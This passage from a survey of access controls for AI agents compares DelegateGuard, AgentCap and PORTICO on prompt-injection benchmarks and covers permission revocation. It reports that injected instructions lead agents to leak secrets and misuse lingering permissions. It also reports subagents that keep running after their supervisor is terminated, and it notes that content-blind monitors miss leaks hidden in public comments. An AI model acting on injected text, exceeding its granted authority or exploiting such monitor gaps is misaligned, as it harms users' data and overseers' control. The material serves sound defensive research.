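DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list at preventing leaks. But it blocked all ten attempts in another set of tests, which the fixed list had permitted. In these tests, a subagent tried to act after the task had been cancelled or to send the wrong data to an allowed destination.

In a separate test with longer conversations, leaks fell from 84% of attacked runs to 20%. The remaining leaks were all in the code review workflow, where every attacked run leaked. A code reviewer legitimately posts comments that outsiders can read, and DelegateGuard doesn't examine their content. The paper proves that any monitor that ignores content has this limit, because it must treat a harmless comment and one containing a secret alike. The test fixer with access to a public bug tracker had the same problem.

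Each check takes only one or two microseconds, so speed isn't a problem. The adapter matters much more than speed. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to the first grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, because every subagent could then legitimately inherit that destination.

### AgentCap

DelegateGuard gives an agent a grant for a whole task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that issues a separate permission for each tool call, as follows:

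1. The model proposes a call and states its purpose.
2. A policy engine checks, among other things, whether that purpose is acceptable for the tool, whether the agent has completed any required earlier steps, and whether sensitive values come from a trusted source.
3. If every check passes, the engine signs a short-lived token for that action and resource. A token for sending money, for example, lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment.
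4. A gateway verifies the token before it forwards the call to the tool.

An agent can delegate a token only within the same session. If a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls left, e the expiry time and d the remaining levels of delegation, the new token must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The gateway verifies the chain from the last token back to the first, and the chain is invalid if any token in it has been revoked. A derived token must cover the same resource as the original, so an agent with a token for the code folder can't derive one for a single file in it. The policy engine has to issue the narrower token, which makes delegation safe but rather inflexible.

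The researchers tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases, and on a second set of prompt injection tests, InjecAgent, with 1,054.

| Tests and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% and 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% and 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% and 69.9% |
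| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% and 69.9% |

With no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by two to seven percentage points. Some of the attacks that still worked aimed only to make the model write something, which a check on tool calls can't stop. Others used values that the policy had not marked as sensitive or untrusted.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentCap matched Progent's attack success rate and completed more tasks under attack (74.9% compared with 59.6%). The comparison is slightly uneven because a model wrote Progent's policies as it went along, while the researchers wrote AgentCap's by hand for each set of tasks, though they froze them before testing. Each result also comes from a single run, and no attacker adapted to the defence.

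These benchmark results mainly concern individual tool calls. The evidence about delegation comes from small controlled scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session. AgentCap took a median of 151.4 microseconds to check a three-level delegation chain, which is much slower than DelegateGuard but negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

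### Why permissions outlast the task

People notice when a permission hasn't been granted because work stops, but work continues if everyone forgets to withdraw it afterward. Capability systems can make access to a resource revocable, and Claude Cowork's session tokens can be cancelled separately from the user's login, but a person or program still has to decide when the work is over.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes subagents that keep running, unsupervised, after the main agent supervising them has been terminated. It recommends sending the stop signal down the chain and rechecking authority at every sensitive action. DelegateGuard does the equivalent for permissions. If the user cancels the main agent's grant, a subagent that resumes later will no longer have a valid grant.

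Signed tokens make it harder to revoke permissions quickly. A service can verify the signature without contacting the token's issuer, which is fast but doesn't check whether the token has been cancelled. AOS proposes that each grant specify the longest acceptable delay in revocation, and that high-risk permissions be short-lived and checked online. Tallam would give every permission an expiry time and require agents on long jobs to renew it periodically.

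A subagent may also deserve less trust before anyone revokes a credential. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) allows a subagent's requests to be restricted when an agent above it shows signs of trouble, even if the subagent's own credential is still valid. This is prudent, but a false alarm about one agent could then interrupt all its subagents.

### PORTICO and lingering authority

A time limit only approximates the length of the work. If the test fixer repairs the library in four minutes, a 20-minute permission leaves 16 minutes in which injected text could lead it to misuse the permission. If the repair takes 25 minutes, the permission expires before the work is done. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) takes its title from its term for a temporary permission that remains after the reason for it has ended. ThePORTICO system it describes ties each extra permission to a period of work instead of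 a number of minutes.

Somebody first writes a contract for the task that lists the starting permissions, the extra permissions the agent may request, the events that end these permissions, and the actions that are never allowed. In the paper's example, a coding agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file to another.

| Event | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|
| The task starts | Gives access to the first file and its test |
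| The agent tries to read unrelated packaging notes | Refuses, because the contract forbids it |
| The agent requests the second file | Grants access through a temporary reference called a *handle* |
| The agent reads and edits the second file | Allows it while the handle is valid |
| The tests pass | Cancels the handle and removes it from the agent's options |
| The agent tries the old handle again | Refuses |

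The model can't end or extend a permission by announcing that it has finished. PORTICO accepts only trusted events, such as a decision by the user or a test result from a process that PORTICO started. To use the second file again, the agent needs a new grant based on a new event.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread the file, PORTICO always refused and the other version always allowed it. Six tests of changes made through old handles had the same result. The design should produce this result, so the tests show that the mechanism works but not how often an agent would misuse a lingering permission.

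PORTICO's effect on task completion is easier to judge. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents using PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions. Agents that could not request anything beyond their starting permissions completed only 21%, so the temporary grants are clearly useful. In another comparison, on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 with a version that did not revoke permissions. Some contracts had ended a permission too early or offered no way to get it back.

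Most of these results come from one open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. Someone also has to write PORTICO's contract, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that takes. A user is unlikely to write one for every failing test, but a software team could reuse a contract that ends extra access whenever the tests pass.

### What revocation can't undo

When PORTICO revokes access to a file, whatever the agent has already read stays in its context. If the tax sorter reads a bank statement and then loses access to the folder, the model can still repeat the account number in a later message, and the company that runs the model has already received the text. Revoking access helps most if it happens before an injected instruction leads the agent to read something private.

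Starting a new conversation for each task removes the text from the model's input, unless the agent has saved it in a notes file that the next conversation loads. Within a task, a subagent can keep text out of the main conversation. Claude Code's subagents work in their own context and return only a result, so the tax sorter could have a subagent read the bank statement and report only which subfolder it belongs in. The account number would stay out of the main conversation if the subagent left it out of the report, and a harness could ensure this by accepting only the name of an existing subfolder.

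Actions can be permanent too. Tallam's design pairs each change with an action that reverses it where possible, so the system could move a wrongly sorted document back. It requires explicit authorisation for actions that can't be reversed, such as sending an email. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly recommends stricter limits for irreversible tasks than for reversible ones. A subagent could therefore inherit permission to draft an email to the accountant, while permission to send it stays with the user.
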